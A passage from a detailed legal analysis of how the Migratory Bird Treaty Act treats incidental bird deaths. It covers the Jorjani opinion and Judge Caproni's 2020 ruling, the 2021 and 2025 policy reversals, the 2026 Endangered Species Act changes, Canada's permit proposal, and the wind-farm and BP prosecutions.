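Wind power was his best example. The Service published voluntary guidelines for wind farms and promised to consider compliance when deciding whether to recommend prosecution, but it said it could not absolve anyone. A company could follow every guideline and still be guilty when a bird hit a blade. It would know what the law forbids but not whether officials would enforce it, and without a general permit it could not protect itself from prosecution. That is unfair, but the department could fix it with a permit scheme.

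Courts can also deal with unfairness one defendant at a time. In 1989 a federal judge in Idaho threw out a case against a farmer named Rollins, who had applied pesticide with due care and killed a flock of geese. The judge held that the Act was too vague as applied to him, because he was using a common farming method and had no fair warning that it was criminal. Jorjani cited the case as proof that the broad reading was unworkable, while Caproni took it as proof that judges could protect people like Rollins without rewriting the statute for everyone else. Caproni's argument is more convincing, since CITGO and Apollo had years or months of warning and Rollins had none.

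### What changed for the Service and for companies

On April 11, 2018, the Service's principal deputy director told staff to stop basing comments, recommendations or requirements on any authority to regulate incidental take. The Service would no longer withhold a permit or demand protective measures over concerns about incidental take under the Act.

The memo came with a list of questions and answers, including one about a landowner who demolishes a barn with owls nesting in it. According to the answer, the owls' deaths are not a violation unless the purpose is to kill them, and the landowner's knowledge that they will die "is not relevant". The 2017 policy therefore gave people the same protection whether or not they knew their actions would kill birds.

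Before the change, the Service had usually prosecuted only after other methods failed. It warned companies about dangerous equipment, published advice for each industry and negotiated repairs. According to a document in the department's files, officials brought cases only in limited circumstances, such as when a company ignored repeated warnings or when large numbers of birds died. The possibility of prosecution gave companies a reason to cooperate. Jorjani regarded that pressure as the harm his opinion would remove, while Tompkins saw it as the benefit of the law because companies had netted oil pits and made power lines safer "at little societal cost", though she gave no figures for that cost.

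Caproni found that the December opinion "substantially removes prior incentives" for companies to take precautions. Her evidence included sworn declarations, former department employees' accounts of their work with industry, and records of investigations leading companies to adopt better practices. She also described an oil spill in Great Harbor, Massachusetts, that killed 29 birds. The Service declined to investigate because the deaths were incidental.

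The spill clearly shows how the policy worked, but it is one incident, described in a brief supporting the groups that sued. Caproni's ruling contains no count of the cases that agents dropped, the companies that removed their nets or the additional birds that died. State rules and concern for their reputations may have led companies to keep some precautions. The finding about incentives is still believable, because a company that no longer risks prosecution has one less reason to spend money on nets.

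### Why a court could review an internal opinion

Conservation groups sued in May 2018, and eight states led by New York followed in September. The department asked Caproni to dismiss the cases. She mostly refused in July 2019, in an earlier ruling with the same title, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (Caproni, 2019).

The groups and states had to show that the opinion was likely to injure them. New York argued that some of its own birds would probably die if companies took fewer precautions. Under state law, it owns all wildlife that is not in private hands, including well over 300 species of birds that the Act protects.

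The department replied that nobody could know how companies would respond. Caproni answered that Jorjani had justified the opinion by saying that the threat of prosecution, which he called a sword of Damocles, changed how businesses behaved. The department therefore could not call it speculation that removing the threat would change their behaviour too.

She also held that the opinion was a final agency action, so courts could review it. An action is generally final when the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. Jorjani's opinion fits that description because it bound the department, and the Service rewrote its staff instructions less than four months later.

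Caproni sided with the department on one point, dismissing a claim that it should have invited public comment before issuing the opinion. But she later treated the lack of public comment as a reason to defer less to the department.

### Aiming at a bird without meaning to kill it

The two sides disagreed about what Jorjani had decided. The groups and states said he had added a guilty-mind requirement to the misdemeanour, an intent to take or kill. If they were right, they would have won at once, because the Second Circuit's FMC decision, which bound Caproni, had ruled out any such requirement. The department said he had only defined the prohibited act, by limiting it to conduct "directed at" birds.

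Caproni used an example to show that these requirements are different. A child throws rocks at birds in a pond to see them fly, and one rock kills a bird. The child aimed at the birds but did not intend to kill any. The child would be innocent under a rule that requires an intent to kill, but has committed the prohibited act under the department's version, where strict liability makes the lack of that intent irrelevant.

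Jorjani's words favour the groups' interpretation. He wrote that the Act applies only to actions "that have as their purpose the taking or killing of migratory birds", and the child's purpose was to watch them fly. The Service's answer about the barn owls also depends on whether the landowner meant to kill them. Caproni thought the opinion's text strongly suggested a requirement of intent, but she accepted the department's version for the purposes of the case. That made her task harder, because FMC no longer settled the dispute and she had to decide for herself what "kill" means.

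Even the department's version is difficult to apply. Suppose a worker hoses birds' nests off a bridge because he wants it clean before he paints it. Caproni listed this in one passage among the acts directed at birds, but later said the December opinion made it lawful. She was inconsistent, but the guidance she was working from was also unclear. A test based on what an act is aimed at needs some way to describe the aim, and it is accurate to say the worker is aiming at the nests or at the dirt on the bridge.

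### How the judge read "kill"

The department asked only for the modest deference set out in the 1944 case *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, under which a court gives an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Caproni gave the opinion no deference because it broke suddenly with more than forty years of practice, it had not gone through public comment, and she saw no evidence that Jorjani had consulted the Service, whose staff had the relevant experience.

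The department had also argued that the opinion would bring order to decades of contradictory rulings. Caproni thought the department exaggerated the contradictions, but she understated them. She described the Eighth Circuit's logging decision as being about habitat, although the Forest Service had conceded in that case that logging would kill nesting birds. She also wrote that no court of appeals had taken a different view of "kill", discounting the Eighth Circuit's tentative statement that the word covers only the conduct of hunters and poachers.

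Caproni's own interpretation starts, like Tompkins's, from the ordinary meaning of "kill" in dictionaries of the time. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a workman "kills" a bystander when his hatchet head flies off and hits the man, even though the workman aimed at nobody. The Act adds "by any means or in any manner", which Jorjani had taken to mean any method of hunting. Caproni replied that this may be right for "hunt", but the phrase also applies to "kill", and dumping oil waste is one means of killing a bird.

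She found support in the Supreme Court's 1995 decision on the Endangered Species Act. The majority discussed a developer who drains a pond knowing that this will kill endangered turtles, and it rejected the dissent's view that he would be liable only if he wanted to get at a turtle. The decision offers limited support because the Endangered Species Act also forbids "harm".

Caproni held that the neighbouring verbs could not narrow "kill", because *noscitur a sociis* can resolve an ambiguity but cannot create one, and "kill" is broad without being ambiguous. She cited, among other authorities, Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Yates v. United States* (2015), but the outcome of that case favours Jorjani. A fishing captain had undersized fish thrown overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". A fish is a tangible object in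 ordinary English, but the Court reversed his conviction, and the lead opinion relied partly on the words beside "tangible object". So judges sometimes use neighbouring words to narrow a meaning that looks clear in isolation.

This makes the list of verbs the best textual argument for the narrow reading, especially together with the rule of lenity. The strongest argument against that reading is the plain meaning of "kill" and "by any means", since neither requires the killer to be aiming at a bird. The later verbs about possession and transport also make it harder to read the whole list as hunting methods.

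The statute's text supports the broad reading better than Jorjani's, partly because the broad reading is correct if either "take" or "kill" covers unintended deaths, while Jorjani had to be right that neither does.

### What the ruling settled

The department asked Caproni to leave the opinion in place while it reconsidered. She instead vacated it, which removed its legal effect. She reasoned that the department could not fix a conflict with the statute by explaining itself better, and that vacating the opinion would only undo a recent change.

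The ruling stopped the department from relying on the opinion, but it left the law in the rest of the country as it was. Trial judges elsewhere did not have to follow Caproni, and the CITGO decision still bound those in the Fifth Circuit. Caproni expressly took no view on whether the common-law definition of "take" was correct, and she did not restore Tompkins's opinion. One set of conservation groups had asked her to reinstate the earlier policy but dropped the request. The department could still pursue the same reading by regulation, and it had proposed a rule to do so six months before the ruling.

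The government began an appeal, which could have produced a more authoritative answer, but dropped it, so neither the Second Circuit nor the Supreme Court reviewed Caproni's interpretation of "kill". In March 2021, under President Biden, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Permanent Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37050* (2021) formally revoked Jorjani's opinion. In April 2025, under President Trump, the acting Solicitor cancelled that revocation in the department's *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025), but acknowledged that a court had vacated the original opinion.

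## From the 2021 rules to the position in 2026

On January 7, 2021, thirteen days before President Trump left office, the Fish and Wildlife Service published a rule that turned the 2017 opinion into a regulation. The government was still appealing Judge Caproni's ruling at the time. The rule limited the Act's bans on pursuing, hunting, taking, capturing and killing birds to actions directed at birds. A new Solicitor can cancel an old opinion with a short memo, but an agency must publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision to repeal a regulation. The rule should therefore have protected companies for longer than the opinion did, but it was in force for less than nine months.

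### The January rule and its repeal

Conservation groups and a coalition of states sued on January 19. In their complaint (State Impact Center, 2021), the states used Caproni's words to argue that the rule was in "direct conflict" with the Act.

The rule was due to take effect on February 8. Because major rules need at least 60 days' notice, the Service moved the date to March 8, by which time President Biden was in office. The rule took effect that day, and Robert Anderson, the department's principal deputy solicitor, revoked the 2017 opinion that contained its legal reasoning. The Service could have delayed the rule again, but it thought proposing a repeal would be quicker and more transparent.

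Anderson gave two reasons in the U.S. Department of the Interior's memo. The first was Caproni's ruling. The second was that Canada had questioned whether the opinion was consistent with the 1916 convention, as amended in 1995, and the opinion had not analysed this. Canada's objection is a good reason for a government to be cautious about its treaty obligations, but it is weaker evidence of what "kill" meant in 1918, because the convention did not deal with pollution until 1995.

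The Fish and Wildlife Service announced the repeal on October 4, effective December 3, in *Regulations Governing Take of Migratory Birds; Revocation of Provisions* (2021). Most of its reasons came from Caproni, but it added a useful argument about the list of verbs. Jorjani had read "take" and "kill" narrowly because he thought that "pursue", "hunt" and "capture" all require a purpose. The Service replied that people also capture birds by accident, in traps set for other animals or in netting meant to keep swallows from nesting under bridges. Only two of the five verbs, "pursue" and "hunt", then plainly require a purpose, which makes it harder to argue that they control the meaning of the rest.

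The Service also argued, as a fallback, that if the Act was ambiguous, the agency could choose the reading that better protected birds. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that argument in 2024, when it held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. Neither party's appointees can now expect a judge to defer to their reading of "kill", so the department's reversals affect whom its agents investigate far more than how a court would rule.

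### Permits that never arrived

The October rule deleted the January text without replacing it. The Service planned to add the broad reading and a permit system to the regulations later. In the meantime it relied on Director's Order 225, which told staff not to prioritise enforcement against companies that followed recognised practices for avoiding bird deaths. This partly addressed Jorjani's complaint that careful wind farms could not tell whether officials would pursue them. But the deaths remained illegal, and a later director could cancel the order.

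A permit would have given companies firmer protection. The Service asked for ideas in October 2021 and later sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. On December 1, 2023, it withdrew the draft, saying it needed to consider additional "technical comments", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Service did not publish the draft as a proposal.

In October 2024 Representatives Jared Huffman, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have written the ban on incidental take into the Act, set up a permit system and allowed civil penalties. The civil penalties would have been an important change, because they carry much less condemnation than a criminal conviction. Congress did not pass the bill, so the Act's wording was unchanged when Trump returned to office.

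### The restored opinion

On February 3, 2025, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum listed Anderson's memo among the documents that officials should suspend, revise or rescind to promote energy production. The acting Solicitor repealed the memo on April 11 in a one-page opinion, M-37085. It made the 2017 opinion, M-37050, binding on the department again, except for actions within the jurisdiction of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, where Caproni sits.

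Apart from the orders of the President and the Secretary, the U.S. Department of the Interior's only stated reason was that the Biden administration had withdrawn the 2017 opinion "without allowing for proper review by the Court of Appeals". The lack of an appeal ruling doesn't make Caproni's decision wrong, and the acting Solicitor did not respond to her reading of "kill".

The geographical exception is also odd, because Caproni had vacated the opinion altogether rather than just barring the department from using it in her district. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Allows Migratory Bird Killings, Cancels Further Protection* (2025) quotes two law professors. Melinda Taylor of the University of Texas expected a court to find the opinion illegal again, and JB Ruhl of Vanderbilt thought the administration was picking a legal fight to reopen the question.

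A week later the Service abandoned the permits. Its formal notice, *Migratory Bird Permits; Authorizing the Incidental Take of Migratory Birds; Withdrawal* (2025), appeared on April 21. The effort had taken more than three years and drawn 56,963 public comments, according to Doyle (2025) in *Migratory bird permit plans left unhatched by Fish and Wildlife*. The Service has also rescinded Order 225, as it confirms in *Migratory Bird Incidental Take*, a summary of its current position.

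The law firm Sidley wrote in *Fish and Wildlife Revives Incidental Take Saga* that withdrawing the permit proposal had no practical effect. That is right in the short run, because no company had a permit to lose. The loss of Order 225 will matter if a later administration returns to the broad reading, because a company that nets its pits and follows the Service's advice will no longer have a written policy that makes it a low priority for enforcement. Such a company has no need of the order while the narrow reading lasts.

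The second Trump administration has not so far repeated the January 2021 attempt to turn the opinion into a regulation. The Department of the Interior's (2026) regulatory plan for the year includes simpler permits for exhibiting and breeding birds, but no rule on incidental take. The plan covers only priorities, so a rule could still be in preparation. For now the narrow reading depends on an opinion that the next Solicitor could cancel as quickly as the last two did. The department has not been entirely consistent about the narrow reading either, since in July 2025 it announced a review of whether bird deaths at wind farms are "incidental" takings.

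President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, also discourages criminal prosecution. It covers offences that agencies create by regulation, particularly strict liability offences, and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Its effect on bird deaths is limited because the ban on killing birds is in the Act itself. Like the opinion, the order guides officials and does not change what a court can punish.

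The lawsuit that Taylor expected does not seem to have been filed. Holland & Hart's *Recent Protected-Wildlife Developments* (2026), a law firm's survey of the previous year, lists at least six challenges to the new Endangered Species Act rule and mentions nothing under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. The survey may have missed a case, but probably not a major challenge to the restored opinion. Conservation groups may have decided to spend their money on the endangered species cases. They would also risk an appeal that ends with the Supreme Court adopting the narrow reading nationwide.

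### The same reading for endangered species

In 2026 the administration took two steps to extend the directed-act reading to the Endangered Species Act, which had always looked like the harder case.

The first was a July 14 rule, effective two months later, in which the Service and its marine counterpart deleted their definition of "harm". That definition covered some habitat damage, and the Supreme Court had upheld it in 1995 as a reasonable reading of the statute. The two agencies argue in *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026) that a reasonable reading is not enough after *Loper Bright*, and that the best reading is in Justice Scalia's 1995 dissent. Scalia thought that all ten verbs in the definition of "take" describe acts directed "immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". Judge Jones drew her definition of "take"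 in the CITGO case from the same dissent.

On its face the rule dealt only with habitat, but Holland & Hart warned in August that its reasoning applied much more widely. The second step was a directive that the Service's director, Brian Nesvik, sent to his staff on September 14. "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it", he wrote, unless the purpose is to kill or capture them. The example closely resembles the one in the Service's 2018 advice about the landowner who demolishes a barn with owls in it. ABC News reported experts as saying that a timber company could now log a forest knowing that birds in the trees would die.

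Dan Ashe, who ran the Service under President Obama, told reporters that the directive was "a huge loophole" that relieved people of responsibility even for consequences they could easily predict. The Interior Department replied that the ban still covers killing, wounding and trapping protected wildlife. That reply repeats the verbs in the statute but doesn't address the dispute, which is over whether the logger has killed the bats.

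The strongest argument against the directive comes from the Endangered Species Act itself, which Congress amended in 1982 to allow permits for incidental take. Nobody needs a permit for something that is already legal, and in 1995 the Supreme Court's majority treated the permits as strong evidence that the Act covers indirect killing. Tompkins had made a similar argument about the four permits the Service issued under the bird Act, but the agency created those itself, whereas Congress authorized the permits under the Endangered Species Act.

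In the July rule, the agencies suggest that the permits are for cases such as a fishing crew that inevitably catches an endangered fish while trying to catch a common one. The crew is aiming at fish, much as Van Fossan was aiming at birds when he poisoned the wrong ones. But ABC News describes the directive as requiring that the protected animal itself be the target. If so, the crew does not need a permit either, and it is hard to say what the permits are for. If aiming at any animal is enough, the permits still have a use, though a much narrower one than officials have given them for decades.

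Opponents had begun to organise before the directive. On September 10, seven former heads of the two agencies, appointed by presidents of both parties, sent a letter about habitat loss asking the administration to reverse the change, according to the Endangered Species Coalition's *Bipartisan Group of Former Agency Heads Warns Endangered Species Act Rewrite* (2026). States challenged the July rule in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*. Native nations also sued, according to Smith's *Native nations sue over Endangered Species Act changes* (2026). Many of the species have cultural and spiritual importance for the nations' members.

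On October 1 conservation groups asked a court in Seattle to let them add the directive to their existing case against the July rule. Their press release, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), mentions a similar memo from the marine agency and describes the directive as allowing nearly all actions that kill wildlife. As parties to the case, the groups aren't neutral, but their description is fairly close to what Nesvik wrote. Two weeks later the Center sued for the government's internal records on the policy (*Lawsuit Seeks Records on Trump Administration Policy That Allows Killing Endangered Animals*, 2026).

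The directive gives a logging company less protection than the bird opinion gives an oil company, because a conservation group can sue the logger under the Endangered Species Act even if the Service does nothing.

### Canada's different route

Canada carries out the same 1916 convention through its own statute, and it is also trying to reduce the burden on industry. On November 6, 2026, it opened a 30-day consultation on permits for incidental take. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Proposed amendments to the Migratory Birds Regulations, 2022* (2026) would make them available first to National Interest Projects, the large projects that the government lists under the Building Canada Act. The department expects to introduce a broader permit system in late 2027 or early 2028.

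The proposal makes sense only if killing birds incidentally without a permit is illegal in Canada. Both governments want to let valuable projects go ahead, but Canada would keep the ban and allow exceptions by permit, while the United States has stopped enforcing the ban and dropped its plan for permits. Officials can attach conditions to a permit, such as a net over a pond or a season in which nobody may clear trees. The American approach costs companies less but gives officials no such control. However, most Canadian companies will have no permit to apply for until at least late 2027, which leaves them roughly where American companies were before 2017.

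Canadian officials also plan to consult on activities with minimal impacts on birds. A rule for such activities could excuse the homeowner's picture window without relying on prosecutors' restraint, but it would still have to deal with the combined harm from a million windows. The department wants to preserve good outcomes for whole populations of birds. Judging by populations is a sensible way to notice the combined harm, but it does not by itself show which of the million homeowners should do something about it.

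Canada and the United States also define strict liability differently. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a pollution case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person charged with an ordinary regulatory offence can avoid conviction by proving that he took reasonable care. This is close to the defence that Judge MacBride left open in the Corbin Farm case, and the opposite of what Judge Curtin told the FMC jury. A Canadian oil company that had properly netted its pond would have a defence if one duck got through, whereas in Kansas it would have to argue that it could not have foreseen the death.

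### What an operator faces now

While the present administration lasts, the risk of federal prosecution for an unintended bird death is low almost everywhere. In the National Law Review's *The Pendulum Swings Back (Again) on Prohibition of Incidental Take* (2025), lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth expected the department to refrain from enforcement. They also noted that the risk depends on where the birds die, since the appeals courts still disagree. They counted both the Fifth and Eighth Circuits as reading the law narrowly, while the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote in 2021 that only the Fifth had expressly ruled that way. Both counts are defensible, because the Eighth Circuit read "kill" narrowly but called its conclusions tentative.

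The eagle protection statute and many states' bird laws still cover some unintended deaths, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted soon after the 2017 opinion in *NGOs Challenge Department of Interior's New Interpretation of “Incidental Take” Liability* (2018). The firm added that opponents could challenge a federal agency's approval of a project likely to kill birds. Earlier rulings make such challenges harder in the Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits.

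The longer-term risk comes from the statute of limitations. Under Section 3282 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, including misdemeanours, and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act sets no shorter period. If ducks die in a company's pit on July 1, 2026, prosecutors have until the summer of 2031 to charge the company. The next presidential term begins on January 20, 2029, so a new administration would have almost two and a half years to act on deaths the present one ignored.

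The company would object that the government had told it the conduct was legal. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this defence in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973). The chemical company had discharged industrial waste into a river without a permit, contrary to an 1899 statute. For decades the Army Corps of Engineers had treated the statute as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the statute did cover the discharge, but that the chemical company must have a chance to show that the Corps' regulations had misled it. The parallel with bird deaths is close, since both involve an old statute, no requirement of intent and an agency that had publicly adopted a narrow reading.

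An oil company's position in 2026 is weaker in one respect, because the Corps had published regulations, whereas the Interior Department has only an internal opinion. The page that restored the opinion records that a court had vacated it. A company's lawyers would know that the department had reversed itself three times since January 2017, so a judge might conclude that relying on its latest position was risky. Still, it would seem unfair to convict a company for doing what the responsible department had publicly described as lawful, and prosecutors with limited time would probably look for better cases.

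Lack of evidence is another obstacle. If agents do not visit the pit in 2026, there may be no record of which birds died or what killed them, and the carcasses won't last until 2031. A later prosecution is most likely where someone else, such as a state inspector or the company itself, kept records.

### One uncovered pit in three states

Suppose an operator finds dead ducks in an oil pit in 2025 but leaves it uncovered, and more ducks die there in July 2026. Nets are the standard precaution, and Defenders of Wildlife and other groups gave them as an example in their 2018 lawsuit over the Jorjani opinion. Interior's agents currently have instructions to treat the 2026 deaths as lawful, whether the pit is in Texas, Kansas or the old oil country of western New York. The exception for Caproni's court doesn't apply to the New York pit, because the Southern District covers Manhattan, the Bronx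 and some counties to the north. The oil wells are in the Western District, as was FMC's pond at Middleport.

The three operators would be in very different positions if a new administration charged them in 2030.

| Location | Charge of taking the ducks | Charge of killing the ducks | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Fifth Circuit) | Fails under the CITGO decision | Undecided, but a footnote in CITGO favours the operator | The pit was not aimed at birds |
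| Kansas (Tenth Circuit) | Likely to succeed, because the operator could foresee more deaths | Likely to succeed for the same reason | The government had called the deaths lawful |
| Western New York (Second Circuit) | Depends on how far the FMC decision extends | The same, but with direct support from FMC, which upheld convictions for killing | FMC covers only makers of dangerous poisons |

In Kansas, the ducks from 2025 are the strongest evidence against the operator because they show knowledge that the pit was dangerous. The birds in Dale Walker's exhaust pipes similarly put him on notice about his other equipment. In Texas, the operator's knowledge is irrelevant to a charge of taking.

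New York is the least predictable, because a judge there could reasonably decide either way on whether an oil pit is similar enough to FMC's pesticide pond for that ruling to apply. Caproni's reading of "kill" would help prosecutors, but a judge in western New York would not have to follow it.

A net would remove nearly all of this risk in each state. The maximum fine is $15,000 per offence, so an operator who thinks there is a one in ten chance of conviction on one count has an expected fine of at most $1,500, leaving aside jail and harm to its reputation. That may or may not cover the cost of a net, depending on the size of the pit. Unless state law requires a net, the operator in Texas has even less reason to buy one than the operator in Kansas, though the danger to ducks is the same.

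## Wind farms and Deepwater Horizon: how the Act has been enforced

Companies can cover an oil pit with a net to protect birds, but they have no equally simple remedy for a badly placed wind turbine. Between 2013 and 2022 the Justice Department prosecuted Duke Energy Renewables, PacifiCorp Energy and ESI Energy over birds killed by their turbines. All three cases were in Wyoming, where the Tenth Circuit's foreseeability test applies. The companies all pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide how the Act applies to a wind farm.

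### Three wind companies in Wyoming

Duke's guilty plea in November 2013 led to the first conviction of a wind company under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Utility Company Sentenced in Wyoming for Killing Protected Birds at Wind Projects*. Between 2009 and 2013, the company had found 14 golden eagles and 149 other protected birds dead at two of its wind farms in Converse County, Wyoming.

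The prosecutors focused on what Duke did before it built the wind farms. A utility can put guards on an existing power pole, but in 2013 the only proven way to make a badly placed turbine safe was to shut it down (curtailment). Before building, a developer therefore had to survey the birds, consult officials, and then move the planned turbines or give up the site. The Fish and Wildlife Service had warned Duke about the danger, and Duke acknowledged building the farms in a way it knew would probably kill birds.

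Duke paid $1 million, of which $400,000 was a fine. Another $340,000 went to protect eagle habitat, $160,000 to a wildlife foundation and $100,000 to the state of Wyoming. The company also received five years' probation and expected to spend about $600,000 a year on a plan to reduce bird deaths. Over the five years, the plan would cost about three times the $1 million Duke paid.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced PacifiCorp's very similar plea a year later, in a release with the same title. PacifiCorp had found 38 golden eagles and 336 other protected birds dead at two wind farms. It paid $2.5 million, mostly to the wildlife foundation, and its compliance plan would cost about $600,000 a year. Both companies had cooperated with investigators and begun trying to reduce the deaths before they pleaded guilty. Both also had to apply for eagle permits, which allow a limited number of unintended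 deaths.

ESI, a subsidiary of the energy company NextEra, had been much less cooperative. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ESI Energy LLC, Wholly Owned Subsidiary of Nextera Energy Resources LLC*, it acknowledged that at least 150 eagles had died since 2012 at 50 of its 154 wind farms. The charges covered nine of those eagles, according to Associated Press reporter Brown (2022). ESI had chosen not to apply for eagle permits anywhere in the country.

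In March 2019 the Service wrote to ESI's agents about two wind farms planned at Cedar Springs, also in Converse County. Using figures from the developer's own consultant, it warned that the turbines could kill 44 golden eagles and 23 bald eagles in five years, and it advised against building them. It repeated this advice in July and September. If ESI went ahead anyway, the Service wanted it to apply for a permit and shut the turbines down during daylight in certain seasons. ESI built the farms without applying for a permit or shutting the turbines down at those times.

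The court fined ESI $1.86 million and ordered it to pay $6.21 million in restitution. During its five years of probation, ESI must spend up to $27 million on measures to protect eagles and pay $29,623 for each further eagle its turbines kill or injure. The court also gave it three years to apply for permits at 50 wind farms.

The Service sent its warnings while the Jorjani opinion was in force, so the Interior Department was treating unintended deaths as lawful under the bird Act. But the dead eagles that the Justice Department lists from Wyoming and New Mexico were all found after Judge Caproni struck down that opinion in August 2020. ESI was therefore punished under a different reading of the Act from the one it had planned under. An oil company that relies on the restored opinion today runs a similar risk. ESI had a weaker excuse than such a company would, however, because the eagle protection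 statute had covered its turbines throughout.

At least 92 of the 150 eagles died in California, but the charges covered only deaths in Wyoming and New Mexico. Both states are in the Tenth Circuit, and prosecutors may have chosen them because the law there was favourable. The government believed that ESI had also violated the eagle statute, but it accepted a plea under the bird Act alone, largely because ESI agreed to seek permits. The strict liability misdemeanour served as a lesser charge on which both sides could settle.

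| Company | Birds in the case | Fine and other payments | Payments per eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke (2013) | 14 golden eagles, 149 others | $1.0 million | $71,000 |
| PacifiCorp (2014) | 38 golden eagles, 336 others | $2.5 million | $66,000 |
| ESI (2022) | 150 bald and golden eagles | $8.1 million | $54,000 |

The last column attributes the whole payment to the eagles and leaves out the cost of compliance plans. Even so, these companies paid far more per bird than FMC did.

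A company pays only for the eagles that somebody finds, though. *Wind turbines aren't the biggest threat to birds* (Doyle, 2025) quotes an Interior Department spokesperson as saying that wind farms under-report eagle deaths "most likely by orders of magnitude". She gave no figures, and the present administration is hostile to wind power, so this is weak evidence. But if ESI had killed ten times as many eagles as were reported, it would have paid only about $5,400 per eagle.

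### BP's $100 million misdemeanour

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. In January 2013 BP pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, including 11 of felony manslaughter and one misdemeanour under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, and agreed to pay $4 billion. The Environmental Law Institute's *BP Criminal Plea Agreement Fact Sheet* (2013) puts the fine for the bird count at $100 million. The money went to a federal wetlands fund, which requires each project it supports to raise an equal amount from non-federal sources.

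The Act's own maximum fine is $15,000, but a general federal statute lets a court impose up to twice the financial gain or loss from an offence, which is how one misdemeanour could cost $100 million. Further deaths can therefore raise the maximum fine, despite the counting rule in the Corbin Farm case, if a court can put a value on the loss.

Even this higher maximum may be too low to make a company careful. Suppose a company saves *G* by skipping a precaution and would be fined 2*G* if convicted. If the chance of conviction is *q*, the expected fine is 2*qG*, which exceeds the savings only if *q* is greater than one half. Very few companies that kill birds face a chance of conviction anywhere near that high.

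BP's plea is also a poor example of strict liability. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, BP admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the deaths and the spill. They had seen clear signs that the well was not secure but failed to take obvious steps to prevent the blowout. Prosecutors could have convicted BP under a rule that required carelessness, but they would have more difficulty under the directed-act reading. BP entered its plea in Louisiana, where the Fifth Circuit's 2015 CITGO decision would now give a company in its position a complete defence to a charge of taking birds.

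### How few deaths lead to charges

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still publishes national bird-death estimates from 2017. The table combines the agency's separate figures for power line collisions and electrocutions.

| Cause | Estimated deaths per year | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2.4 billion | 1.4 to 3.7 billion | 72% |
| Building glass | 599 million | 365 to 988 million | 18% |
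| Vehicles | 214.5 million | 89 to 340 million | 6.5% |
| Poison | 72 million | not given | 2.2% |
| Power lines | 31.1 million | 8.9 to 68.9 million | 0.9% |
| Communication towers | 6.6 million | not given | 0.2% |
| Oil pits | 750,000 | 500,000 to 1 million | 0.02% |
| Land-based wind turbines | 234,000 | 140,000 to 328,000 | 0.007% |

Some of these numbers are out of date. WEST's *What's Killing Birds in the US?* (2025), a brief from an environmental consultancy, uses newer estimates of 96 million deaths from vehicles and about 304,000 from turbines. The new vehicle figure is less than half the old one, which suggests how uncertain all these estimates are. The order of the main causes stays the same.

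Even counting all of ESI's eagles, the three wind cases involved 687 birds, about as many as turbines kill in a day. In October 2023, nearly 1,000 migrating birds died at a Chicago exhibition hall after its lights confused them, according to the Chicago Audubon Society. No prosecution seems to have followed, although the Interior Department was applying the broad reading at the time.

A simple count of deaths makes prosecutors' choice of targets look worse than it was, because some deaths matter much more than others to a species. The Service put the US population of golden eagles at about 40,000 in 2016. Lewis Grove of the American Bird Conservancy told Doyle that "hundreds of adult golden eagles" die each year because of wind power. If so, wind power kills at least one golden eagle in 200 every year. WEST notes that hunters, by contrast, legally shoot 40 to 50 million game birds a year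 while the numbers of ducks and geese have grown.

The Service thinks habitat loss is the greatest threat to birds, but has no estimate for it. Prosecutors could do little about it even under the broad reading, since Tompkins and Jorjani agreed that the Act does not cover habitat loss.

### Eagle permits

The eagle protection statute offers an alternative to prosecution. A wind farm can apply in advance for a permit to kill a limited number of eagles unintentionally. The Service may grant the permit only if the expected deaths are compatible with preserving eagles, the permit protects an interest in a particular locality, killing eagles is not the purpose of the activity, and the company cannot practicably avoid the deaths. The company must reduce the deaths as far as practicable and pay for measures that offset the rest.

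A permit therefore makes the company both take care and pay for the remaining harm, as Shavell's model recommends. It also spares a careful company the condemnation of a criminal conviction. But the payment alone may be too small to matter much. At the rate in ESI's plea agreement, the 67 eagles predicted for Cedar Springs would have cost about $2 million over five years, while ESI and its affiliates had received hundreds of millions of dollars in tax credits for their wind power. The permit's requirement to avoid deaths, for example by stopping turbines when eagles are nearby, would probably have cost more than the payment.

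The Service introduced these permits in 2009 but struggled to get companies to use them. *Permits for Incidental Take of Eagles and Eagle Nests* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024) added general permits, which a project can obtain without individual review by accepting standard conditions. According to *Interior demands eagle data from wind developers* (Stevenson, Doyle and Storrow, 2025), a wind farm can qualify if all its turbines are at least two miles from any golden eagle nest and 660 feet from any bald eagle nest, among other standards. The Service estimated that more than 80 percent of existing land-based turbines in the lower 48 states might be eligible.

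Standard conditions make permits cheaper and quicker to get, but they could leave out an unusual danger at a particular site. Permits also protect a company only as long as officials are willing to issue them, and in early 2025 the Service stopped issuing general permits to wind farms.

### The 2025 review of wind farms

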